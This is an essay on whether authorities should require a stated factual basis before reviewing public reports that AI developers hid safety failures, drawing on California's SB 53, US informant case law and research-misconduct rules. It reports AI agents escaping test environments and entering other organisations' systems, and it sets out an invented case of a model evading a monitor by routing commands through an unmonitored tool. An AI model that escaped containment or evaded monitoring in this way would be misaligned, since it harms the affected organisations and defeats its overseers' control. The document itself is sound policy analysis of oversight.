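# Factual-basis requirements for reports that an AI developer concealed safety failures

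## What the requirement is and at which stage it applies

A factual-basis requirement is a rule that anyone who accuses another of wrongdoing must say which facts support the accusation, and how they know them, before an authority has to look into it. The question here is whether governments should adopt such a rule for reports that an AI developer hid a safety failure. This became a practical question after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, ordered a state office to take reports about the most powerful AI models from the public as well as from developers. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

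Suppose an engineer at an AI company uses the reporting portal of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to say that an agent escaped from a test in March, and that her managers know but have decided to tell nobody. She attaches nothing. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites members of the public to file such reports confidentially. An official must then decide whether to look into hers. The stated basis of a report is the part that says which facts support the allegation and how the person reporting knows them. The dispute is over whether the official should be free to set her report aside if it lacks a stated basis.

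### Who reports, and what each can see

A third-party report is a report about a developer by anyone other than the company itself. The term covers the engineer's message, even though she works there. It also covers reports from contractors, outside evaluators, customers, victims, competitors and watchdog groups, who see very different things.

Employees can see the most evidence, though not all of them do. Someone on the safety team may read the transcripts, which are logs of what an agent did and wrote, while a colleague on another team only hears about them secondhand. Contractors are often close to the evidence too. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the leading companies frequently use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). A contractor will usually know what the test showed but may never learn what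 management did with the result.

Outside evaluators know their own tests thoroughly. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs with two companies' models. That count doesn't include any of the developers' own runs. Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

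A victim sees what reached its own machines, sometimes before the developer does. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, from Hugging Face. Customers and competitors see how a released product behaves. Watchdog and campaign groups mostly work from published documents and the press. When Public Citizen and three other groups sued five AI companies in November 2026, their complaint cited news stories for several of the incidents listed at its start (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Independent researchers can learn more from traces that agents leave on public websites. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that Transluce, a research laboratory, used such traces to date the earliest known activity in one series of incidents to March 2026, and possibly November 2025, rather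 than May 2026.

Someone who alleges concealment is claiming both that a safety failure occurred and that the developer knowingly kept quiet about it. Victims, evaluators and researchers can often provide evidence of the failure, but few people besides employees were present in the meeting or message thread where the concealment took place.

### What counts as concealment

Concealment means withholding or misstating a safety failure that the developer had a duty to disclose or had publicly promised to disclose. These duties and promises come from two kinds of document.

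An incident-reporting law requires developers to tell an authority about certain serious events within a set time. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. That category includes loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury, but a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

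The other is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer of that size breaks the law if it violates its own framework.

If the escaped agent hurt nobody, the engineer's employer may have had no legal duty to report the escape. Lemieux and Abouzeid read the statute as excluding nearly every incident in their 2026 record, and Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that it did not cover the Hugging Face attack. An expert plan that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November would extend the disclosure rules to loss-of-control events, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Under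 the current law, her charge would probably have to rest on a public promise or a misleading statement. OpenAI made a promise of roughly this kind in September 2026, when it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Three other things can look like concealment from outside. The most common may be an event that the developer has not noticed. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts to find those cases, but the scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet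 access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while assembling material to share with METR, and found in it a fourth incident, from January. Before then, an outsider who knew of the fourth incident could reasonably have suspected Anthropic of hiding it, when in fact the company had not yet found it.

The line is less clear when a developer did not look very hard. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training or test runs behind two of its reported cases, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Such a gap is a weakness in monitoring, and it becomes concealment only if the company knew of it and told the public, or an authority to which it owed the truth, that monitoring was complete. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges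 that the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Of the two, only ignoring a sign implies that the company saw it. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A disagreement about what a safety framework requires can also be mistaken for concealment. In September 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. It is easy to check whether a document is on a website. If OpenAI read its commitment more narrowly than the watchdog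 did, they disagree about what the text means, and an authority can settle that without searching for anything hidden. Such disputes are more likely when the wording is loose. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison quotes Anthropic as promising that it "will notify" the US government if a model needs protections above a certain level, and Google DeepMind as saying that it will "aim to share" information about models that pose a serious public risk. A breach of Anthropic's commitment would be fairly easy to recognise, but people will argue over whether Google DeepMind made a promise at all.

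SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar provision in Microsoft's framework, which promises to publish information about a model's capabilities, limitations and risk level while taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information". A developer conceals a failure if it redacts an escape that it had a duty to disclose, but not if it discloses the escape and redacts the design of the test environment as a trade secret. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so someone who finds no public record of an incident cannot tell whether the developer hid it or reported it to the state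 in confidence.

### Five decisions

Authorities make at least five decisions about a report and its author, and each can have its own standard for what the report has to show.

1. Protecting the reporter. If the company dismisses the engineer, a court or labour agency asks what she believed when she reported and on what grounds. The answer a law demands is the protection standard. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation or a serious danger.
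2. Accepting the report. Intake is the receiving and logging of a report before anyone judges its merits. California's statute lists four items for the form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. How the reporter knows is not among them.
3. Opening a review. A review is an authority's examination of whether an allegation has merit, short of a formal finding. The review threshold is what a report must contain or show before the authority must, or may, begin one. If the reviewer concludes that the evidence supports the allegation, that conclusion is called substantiation.
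4. Compelling documents. An authority with subpoena power can order the developer to hand over records. California's Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026.
5. Finding a violation. A court, or an agency with the power to do so, weighs the evidence from both sides and rules. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that no court had yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

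Each step after intake takes more work than the one before, and a mistake does more damage. Logging a worthless report takes a clerk a few minutes. A needless review takes a specialist a week, a needless subpoena makes a company's lawyers and engineers search their files, and a wrong finding can bring penalties for something that never happened. So it makes sense to require little factual basis at intake and a great deal before a finding. Whether to protect the reporter is a separate question. An engineer fired for reporting may deserve her job back even if the office rightly closed her report after an hour, and a customer's report can merit a full review even though the customer has no job to protect.

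This kind of factual-basis requirement applies to the third decision, which is whether an authority must open a review. An office that adopts one can still log every message it receives and can choose to look into a report that does not meet the requirement.

### Stating a basis and proving it

At that stage the engineer has to make a statement but does not have to prove it. She meets the requirement if she writes that on a certain day in March she read a transcript in which the agent connected to an outside server, and that her team leader later told the group to leave the event out of the incident log. The official checks that the report contains these details and that, if true, they would amount to concealment. The review then examines whether they are true. Proving them would require the transcript itself, some assurance that nobody had altered it, the team leader's account and the company's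 explanation, and the engineer may have no lawful way to get any of these.

Lawyers regularly use this distinction. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI alleges its facts "on information and belief", which means that the person making the allegation has grounds to think it true but does not know it personally. The state had already used its subpoena power by then. If its chief lawyer may open a lawsuit on those terms, it would be odd to make an engineer prove her case before anyone would read it. A stated-basis rule does not require such proof.

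Much of the dispute comes from treating the five decisions as one. An outsider can say what she saw and why it made her suspicious, even if, as critics object, she can't prove what is in a developer's logs. Their objection therefore applies to a standard of proof but not to a requirement to state a basis. Defenders warn that a false accusation can ruin a company, but they are thinking of a finding or a headline, and a confidential review produces neither. Others borrow "reasonable cause to believe" from the rules on retaliation and treat it as the test for opening a review. The official would then be judging the reporter's state of mind, when it would be more useful to ask what happened. Even the weaker requirement to state a basis can exclude some reporters, because they have only a suspicion.

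### The two positions

Supporters of the requirement argue that it saves reviewers' time and is fairer to the accused. Few people can judge a claim about a frontier model, and the Institute for Law & AI says that both California offices which receive such reports need access to specialised expertise they must still build up. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew on cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that whistleblower programmes work better with adequate staff and funding. Staff who spend an hour on a message that contains only "they are hiding something" have less time for one that names a model and a date. A developer can answer a charge that a particular agent left a particular test, but it can answer a charge without particulars only by denying everything or opening its records to show that they contain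 nothing. Supporters add that a rival or an aggrieved former employee can make a vague charge in a minute, while an honest reporter with real knowledge loses little by adding three sentences of detail.

Opponents argue that the requirement screens out the worst cases first, because the more thoroughly a developer conceals a failure, the less anyone else can state about it. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that the organisation running an agent also controls the record of what it did, the labels on that record and the timing of any disclosure. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Opponents add that people who do know the facts may have good reason to leave them out. If four people attended the meeting at which managers decided to conceal a failure, a reporter who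 explains how she knows about it has nearly identified herself. Beri and Baker recommend that whistleblowers be able to report anonymously. An office that insists on particulars may receive an anonymous report with the identifying details removed, and then reject it for lacking them.

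## What a stated basis contains

The engineer's short account of the transcript she read and her team leader's instruction has four elements: a specific claim, the facts she offers for it, how she knows them, and her inference from them that something was concealed. A reviewer needs all four, though few reporters will list them separately.

The claim is the accusation, and it should identify the developer, the model or agent, roughly when the failure happened, and what the company left out or misstated. "They are hiding something" is too vague, since the official can't tell whether the hidden thing is an escaped agent or a delayed product. The reporter shouldn't have to cite the law or safety framework that the company broke, because an official can look that up faster than an engineer can.

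Facts here are statements that someone could in principle find to be true or false. Examples are that an agent contacted an outside server on a given day, or that someone gave an instruction to keep the contact out of a log. "Management doesn't care about safety" may be a fair opinion, but no record could show whether it is true.

The source of knowledge is how the reporter learned each fact, and it can differ from one fact to the next. The engineer read the transcript herself, so she has first-hand knowledge of the escape. If she missed the meeting and a colleague told her about the instruction, her knowledge of the cover-up is second-hand. An official who knows this will ask the company for the transcript and try to talk to the colleague.

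The inference is the reasoning that leads from the facts to the accusation. The engineer reasons roughly that the agent escaped, a manager knew, the manager kept the event out of the log, the company discloses only what is in the log, and so the company hid the escape. Any of these steps could be weak. Perhaps the manager wanted the event in a separate security log, or the company's lawyers had already reported it to the state in confidence.

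### From an event to its concealment

Inferring concealment from a safety failure needs special care, because proof that the failure happened doesn't show that the developer knew about it and hid it. For example, an outsider who had proof of Anthropic's January incident before the company found it would have had no evidence that Anthropic knew.

A little probability makes the gap clearer. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely to turn up when that explanation is true. Suppose a researcher finds traces of an escaped agent on a public website, and an official wants to know whether the developer hid the escape or missed it. The agent would have left the same traces either way. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1, so if the official thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, she should think so afterwards. The traces do rule out a third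 possibility, that nothing happened. Now suppose an employee reports an instruction to keep the escape out of the log, and the official judges such an instruction ten times as likely in a company that is hiding an escape as in one that has missed it. If she believes the report, the odds move from even to ten to one. (The numbers are invented, and no one has measured such ratios for AI companies.)

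Facts that bear on whether the developer knew of a failure include an alert that someone acknowledged, a ticket that someone closed, or a sudden change to the test environment the morning after the failure. Outsiders can sometimes supply such facts too, if they were the ones who told the developer. A victim who wrote to the developer about an intrusion and kept the reply can show that the developer knew by the date of that reply. An evaluator who sent the developer its findings and then sees a published report without them can show nearly as much.

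A report that describes who passed the information to whom is more useful than one that states only that "the company knew". One engineer may have read a transcript of the failure and told nobody, so her managers may not have known about it.

### What US courts ask of an informant

American judges have spent decades considering how informants know what they report, because police depend on informants. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a search warrant only on "probable cause", roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. When officers rely on a tip, a magistrate (the official who issues warrants) has to decide how much weight to give it.

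The best-known test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964). Two Houston officers swore that they had "reliable information from a credible person" that Aguilar kept heroin and other drugs at home, but gave no other details about the informant or the information. They got a warrant and found narcotics, and Aguilar was convicted. The Court reversed the conviction. The majority held that a magistrate must learn some of the circumstances that led the informant to his conclusion, and some of the officers' reasons for thinking him credible or his information reliable. Lawyers came to call these the "basis of knowledge" and "veracity" prongs.

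The majority gave two reasons that apply well beyond drug cases. First, a neutral official should draw the inference from the facts, and the officers had given the magistrate nothing to draw it from. In effect, he had accepted the conclusion of an informant he knew nothing about. Second, approving the affidavit would have created a loophole. An officer who could not get a warrant on a mere suspicion could have shared it with a colleague, who could then have sworn that he heard it from a credible person.

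Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made the test stricter in practice in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969). FBI agents had followed a suspected bookmaker on five days and seen him enter an apartment that contained two telephones. An informant whom they called reliable had told them that Spinelli was taking bets on those two numbers. The Court threw out the warrant and reversed his conviction. Nobody had explained how the informant knew. He had not claimed to have placed a bet with Spinelli or watched him work, and if he had heard the story from others, he had not explained why they were reliable. Justice Harlan wrote for the majority that such a thin report could have come from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar". The surveillance added little, since many innocent people visit apartments and have two telephones.

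The only substitute Harlan allowed for a stated source was detail. He pointed to *Draper v. United States*, a 1959 case in which an informant never explained how he knew that a man would bring heroin to Denver by train. But the informant named two possible mornings and described the man's clothes, and on the second morning the police saw a man dressed exactly that way get off the train. A magistrate could reasonably infer from such detail that the informant had a good source.

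The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the two-part test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a local couple, Lance and Susan Gates. The writer said that Susan would drive to Florida on May 3, leave the car to be loaded with drugs, and fly home, and that Lance would fly down a few days after she left and drive the car back. The writer didn't explain how they knew this. A detective found that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for May 5. Federal agents watched Lance take the flight, go to a motel room registered to his wife, and leave the next morning with a woman in a car heading north. A judge issued a warrant based on the letter and these observations, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. The letter was wrong about one detail, since Susan came home in the car.

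The Illinois courts excluded the evidence because the letter failed both parts of the test. The Supreme Court replaced the test with a judgment on the "totality of the circumstances". How the informant knows and whether he is honest still matter, but strength on one point can now make up for weakness on the other. An informant with an unusually good record need not explain how he knows every time, and a detailed first-hand account deserves weight even if its author has doubtful motives. In one of the Court's examples of where the old test had led, a robbery suspect had confessed, handed over $800 of the stolen cash and told police that the gun was in his accomplice's apartment. A Texas court invalidated the resulting warrant because the affidavit did not satisfactorily describe how the suspect knew about the gun.

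Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion also offers an argument that opponents of a stated-basis requirement could use almost unchanged. He wrote that ordinary people do not usually give the basis for their everyday observations, and that no one can know whether an anonymous writer is honest. Almost no anonymous tip would therefore pass if judges applied both parts of the test rigorously, even though such tips often help solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. But the Court still required more than a conclusion, so a sworn statement that an officer "has cause to suspect and does believe" something remains insufficient.

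Two later cases concerned stops on the street and the road, for which police need only "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than probable cause. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller had told Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old who fitted the description, frisked him and took a gun from his pocket. The Court held the search unlawful even though the caller had been right, because anyone who walked past could have described the shirt. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a tip must be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", not only in identifying a person. Otherwise anyone could have an enemy searched by making a phone call. She left open whether a report of a bomb would need to be as reliable before police could act on it.

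The caller in *Navarette v. California* gave a better basis for her report. She told an emergency operator that a silver Ford pickup had just run her off the road, and she gave its number plate. Highway patrol officers found the truck about 19 miles further on, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, then stopped it and found 30 pounds of marijuana. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop in 2014 by five votes to four. Justice Thomas reasoned that someone who reports being run off the road necessarily claims to have witnessed it, that the caller had little time to invent a story because she called soon afterwards, and that a liar would hesitate to use an emergency line that can trace callers. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the first point worthless because the question was not how the caller claimed to know but "whether what she claimed to know was true".

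### What carries over to a regulator

The intrusions in these cases were searches of a home or car, a frisk, and a traffic stop. Their closest counterpart in AI oversight is an order compelling a developer to hand over documents, not the decision to start a review. The Bloomingdale detective began his inquiries on a letter with no stated source, and the Court saw nothing wrong with that. None of the five rulings decided when police *must* follow up a tip. Anyone who cites *Aguilar* to support a strict threshold for review is therefore citing a rule that applied to a later, more intrusive step and that the Court has since abandoned.

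Some of the reasoning still applies. *Gates* suggests that an office should not reject a report because one element is missing if the others are strong. This matters most to an anonymous employee who can't explain how she knows without revealing who she is. If she gives the internal name of a test and the number of alerts it set off, an official can infer that she is close to the evidence, much as the Denver police could from the clothes. The details have to be ones that outsiders lack, so a model's release date and the name of the head of safety don't support that inference if both are on the company's website.

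*J.L.* is directly relevant to inferring concealment. An official may confirm that the developer ran a test in March and that the manager named in the report works there. Those facts identify the test and the manager, as the plaid shirt identified the boy, but they give no reason to think that anyone hid the result.

Scalia's objection has less force against a review threshold than against a traffic stop. A liar can claim to have been in the room, which would be a serious defect if the stated source were supposed to prove the allegation. At the review stage, though, the stated source mainly helps the official check the report. A reporter who says that she was in the room has told the official which meeting to ask about and who else was there. If she invented the meeting, the official has a good chance of finding out.

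Other parts of the case law fit AI reports badly. Police could check the Gates letter by watching an airport, but officials can't watch a meeting that took place four months ago, and most of the evidence is on the accused company's computers. Predictions will seldom help either, although an insider might be able to predict that a forthcoming safety report will leave out a certain test. The *Navarette* majority trusted the caller partly because she called within minutes. A report of a missed deadline under SB 53 can't come that quickly, since the developer has 15 days to file. The majority also trusted her because a false caller risks being traced, but confidential reporting channels are designed to reduce that risk.

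The police could not ask the caller in the Miami bus stop case how he knew about the gun, but an office that runs an online portal can question an anonymous reporter by letting them check back for messages. If a report lacks a source only because nobody asked for it, asking is better than rejecting the report.

### "Credible and specific"

The rules on scientific misconduct are a closer model for wording that governs when to open a review. In the United States, universities and other institutions that receive Public Health Service research money must deal with allegations that their scientists fabricated, falsified or plagiarised work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional assessment*, as it stood in February 2026, an official must promptly check whether the allegation falls within the definition of research misconduct, whether the rules apply to the work in question, and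 whether the allegation is "sufficiently credible and specific so that potential evidence of research misconduct may be identified". If it meets all three criteria, the institution must hold an inquiry.

The phrase already appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional inquiry* (2011), as one of the conditions under which an inquiry "is warranted". The current text comes from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' 2024 revision, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, and its requirements apply from January 1, 2026. Allegations received before that date stay under the 2005 rules unless the institution and the accused agree otherwise in writing, according to ACRP's *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026).

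The second half of the wording is useful because it sets a standard for "credible and specific": the allegation must be good enough for someone to work out where evidence might be. Without it, an official would have to decide how credible is credible enough. An allegation that names a paper and a figure passes, because the official knows which image files to look for. The reporter doesn't need to have the files or explain how she knows, although an official judging credibility will probably want that explanation.

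The Code of Federal Regulations' *Assessment* (2024) also limits this step to "readily accessible information relevant to the allegation". The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees the system, accepts in its guidance that the official may have to look at some evidence to judge whether an allegation is credible and specific, but advises keeping that review narrow (ORI, 2025). The official can do all this before the institution secures the evidence or notifies the accused scientist, so an allegation that does not proceed does limited harm.

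The assessment has no separate test for intent, so someone who spots a duplicated image can trigger an inquiry without evidence that the author meant to deceive. A finding of misconduct, which comes much later, does require that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to Mondaq's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule with Modernized and Streamlined Regulations*.

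The research model is harder to apply to concealment. A duplicated image looks like misconduct on its face, but an unreported escape looks the same whether the company hid it or missed it. A rule for AI reports could follow the research model by requiring only that the allegation *appear* to describe concealment and leaving the question of knowledge to the review. It would then let in many reports of failures that the developer hadn't noticed. Or the rule could require at least one fact that bears on whether the developer knew, which would exclude most victims and outside researchers. I expect the looser version to work better for an office that also wants to hear about failures nobody has noticed, though it would require more reviews.

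The research rules also place the duty on a body that can meet it. The institution that must open an inquiry usually has the notebooks and image files on its own servers. The federal office has more freedom because, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *ORI allegation assessments*, it "may" assess an allegation itself or refer it to the institution. A state office that receives reports about AI developers is like the federal office in what it can see. If lawmakers gave it the institution's duty, its "readily accessible information" would often be only the report and whatever the developer had published.

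A standard form is another way to get usable reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes one for flaws in AI systems, called the AI flaw report. A form reminds people to include details they would otherwise forget, but a threshold is needed to settle what happens if they leave them out. Even a complete flaw report describes only the event. To cover concealment, the form would also need fields for who at the developer knew, how the reporter learned that, and what the developer told the public or the authorities. SB 53's short list of items for incident reports omits these too.

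### One allegation in four grades

In an invented case, a developer's safety framework promises that its release reports will describe any test in which a model evaded monitoring. During an internal evaluation in May, a model found that the monitoring software read only the commands it sent through one tool, and began sending commands through another. The July release report did not mention the test. A state office might receive any of four reports about this, each with more factual support than the last.

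The bare report reads: "Their new model got round the monitoring in a test and they are covering it up." It makes a loose claim and gives no facts, source or reasoning. With little effort, an official can still read the framework to see whether the developer promised to disclose such tests, check whether the release report describes any, and search her own files for similar messages. If the reporter left a way to reply, she can ask which test it was and how he knows. But she can't name a record for the developer to produce. She could ask whether any model had ever evaded monitoring, but the developer could answer no just because it defines evasion narrowly.

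A second-hand report might come from a salesman. In June, a friend on the evaluations team told him that a test in May had ended early because the model was using a channel the monitor didn't read, and that managers had decided to leave the test out of the release report. This gives the official a month, a team and an alleged cause to investigate. She can ask the developer for a list of every evaluation of that model in May, including those it abandoned, and compare it with the release report. She can also ask the salesman what his friend's job is, whether the friend saw the test or only heard about it, and whether the friend would be willing to talk. His answers can also help her avoid counting one rumour several times, since three reports from the sales department may all go back to the same friend.

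The engineer who ran the test can give a first-hand report. She writes that on May 14 she compared the commands the model had run with the monitor's log and found about forty that the monitor had missed. She posted this in the team's message channel, and the head of evaluations replied that they would treat the run as invalid. The official can request both logs and the message thread, and can interview the engineer and the head of evaluations. Calling the run invalid may have been good practice if someone had set up the monitor wrongly. The official's next step is to check whether the team repaired the monitor and ran the test again, and what the model did then. The engineer saw that the monitor had missed commands and that the head of evaluations knew, but she still has to infer why the test is missing from the developer's report.

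The same account becomes a documented report when records are attached. Suppose the engineer sends copies of both logs, a screenshot of the thread and an early draft of the release report that contains a paragraph on the test. The official should first check whether the copies are genuine, which she can do by asking the developer to preserve the originals and comparing them. She can then look up who deleted the paragraph and when, and ask that person why. The draft is the most valuable attachment because it bears on concealment, while the logs only show what the model did. But a reporter can attach only what she had access to, and the company may have moved the paragraph into a confidential filing that she never saw.

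Many reports will not fit one grade. An outside evaluator might have complete logs of a model evading its monitor but only a guess about what the developer's managers did with them. That report is documented on the failure and bare on the concealment. An official who gave it a single grade would either overrate the accusation or discard good evidence of the failure. She would do better to grade the two parts separately and ask the evaluator when it sent the logs to the developer and who replied.

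## Which reports AI laws require an authority to review

A California official could legally set aside all four of these reports, even the one with both logs attached. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers file about themselves, but lets it choose which reports from anyone else to review. The EU's AI Act gives outsiders more ways to report. One of them requires a reasoned account of the facts, but the Act doesn't expressly entitle even a complainant who provides one to a review. The EU's general whistleblower law imposes the strongest duty to check an outsider's allegation, but it binds national authorities, not the office that supervises the largest models.

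### What California's form asks for

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 created, requires Cal OES to set up one reporting mechanism for both developers and the public. The section lists four items for the form (the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use), but it does not require the person filing the report to complete them. It also does not void a report with blank items or require Cal OES to return it for completion, so the office has to set its own policy on incomplete reports.

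A developer can complete all four items from its own files, but an outsider may not know the date. A victim knows when an intruder reached its servers but not when the agent left its test environment, and an employee who heard about the incident from a friend may know only that it happened in the spring. If the form required an exact date, it would exclude people whose main complaint is that the company withheld such details.

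A charge of concealment also depends on when the developer discovered the incident, because its 15 days to report run from discovery. If an agent escaped on March 3 and its developer found out on June 10, the developer had until June 25 to report. A reporter who gives only the March date makes the company look months late even if it is on time. Another reporter may know that a manager acknowledged an alert on March 4, which would bear on when the company discovered the escape, but none of the four items covers this. Cal OES could fix this without new legislation, since the four items are a minimum. It could accept a range of dates and add a question about when the developer learned of the event.

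The second item, the reasons the incident qualifies, is harder still. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
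4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

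The first three kinds of incident all require that someone has already suffered harm. Only the fourth covers a near miss, so most allegations about an escaped or evasive agent would have to fit there. That can be difficult, as in the invented case of the May evaluation, where a model sent commands through a tool that the monitor did not read. The engineer would first have to explain why this was deceptive, since the model might have switched tools because the second one worked better. She would then have to say what the evaluation was for, because the incident falls outside the definition if the evaluation tested whether the model would evade monitoring, but could fall inside it if this was an ordinary coding test. Finally, she would have to argue that forty unmonitored commands showed a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale the statute describes. She might be unable to complete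 this item convincingly even though her documented report proves that the model got past the monitor.

The model must also be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Outsiders can rarely check this. Reporters can guess that a leading company's flagship model passes the threshold, but perhaps only the developer knows whether an unreleased model or a smaller version built for internal use does.

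The public form therefore calls for a legal argument that an official could make better than the reporter. Reporters can say how they know, or who at the company knew, only in the "short and plain statement". The federal rules for civil complaints use the same phrase, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has read it to require enough facts to make a claim plausible. SB 53 applies the phrase to a description of the incident and adds no plausibility test.

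The form has no separate item for concealment. Someone who alleges that a developer hid an incident has to submit the allegation as a report of that incident. SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from lying about following its safety framework, but an allegation of such a lie does not fit the form if no critical safety incident occurred.

Cal OES's SB 53 page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, leads to a portal for submitting reports of critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries in which large developers assess the risks of using their own models internally. Unlike anonymous filing, confidential filing may still let the office know who wrote a report. The page does not mention anonymity or give a rule for incomplete reports. Before the office released its official system, Gray and Noveroske directed companies' lawyers to the contact details on the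 office's website.

### "Shall" and "may"

SB 53 says Cal OES "shall review" reports from frontier developers but only "may review" reports from members of the public. An engineer who reports on her own behalf counts as a member of the public, because the law defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model, which is her employer. Review is also optional for reports from evaluators, victims and watchdog groups.

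Legislators had a practical reason for this distinction. A developer that files a report has access to the logs, has usually examined the event already, and gains nothing by inventing one, whereas anyone can use the public portal. But California therefore requires review of the reports least likely to involve concealment, since a company that reports an incident has disclosed it, though perhaps not fully. If a developer hides an incident, the office can learn of it only through someone else's report, which it isn't required to review.

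SB 53 contains no review threshold for these public reports. Cal OES may decline to open a detailed, well-documented report and may pursue a thin one. Outsiders in California therefore have no right to a review, although much of the argument over requiring a stated basis assumes that they do and that the requirement would take it away from some of them. An amendment could oblige Cal OES to review every public report that states its basis and leave it free to review the others. This would not change the legal position of reports without a stated basis.

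In practice, once an office must review one group of reports, its staff may spend all their time on that group and never review the reports for which review is optional. This could happen in a busy office without anyone deciding that it should. The amendment would protect thin reports better if it also required the office to do a brief check, such as a search for other reports about the same model, before closing one.

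SB 53 does not define "review", set a deadline for one, or require Cal OES to tell whoever submitted a report what it found. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but an official might satisfy that duty by reading a report and filing it. If lawmakers extended the duty to reports from outsiders without saying what a review involves, outsiders might gain very little.

Cal OES has some material that would help it check an outsider's account. Large developers must send it summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. An official who hears that an internal agent escaped in May can check whether the summary for that period describes such a risk and whether the developer filed an incident report. If there is no report, the developer may still have told another authority. Developers must report an incident that poses an imminent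 risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which could be the police. SB 53 also allows Cal OES to designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent, even if it does not require reports to California. A developer that follows such a standard could comply with the law without the state having any record of the incident.

A developer's own report may also be incomplete. Section 22757.13 allows but does not require a company to amend its report if it learns more after filing. Someone inside the company could know that the first report described a brief escape and that engineers later found it had lasted for weeks. Whether the failure to update the report amounts to concealment would depend on whether something else required the update, such as the company's framework or the ban on misleading statements.

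### Who can act on a report

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives the public's reports but cannot fine anyone. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for violations, including hiding something, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General run the reporting mechanism as well, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, but a later Assembly analysis gives that job to Cal OES.

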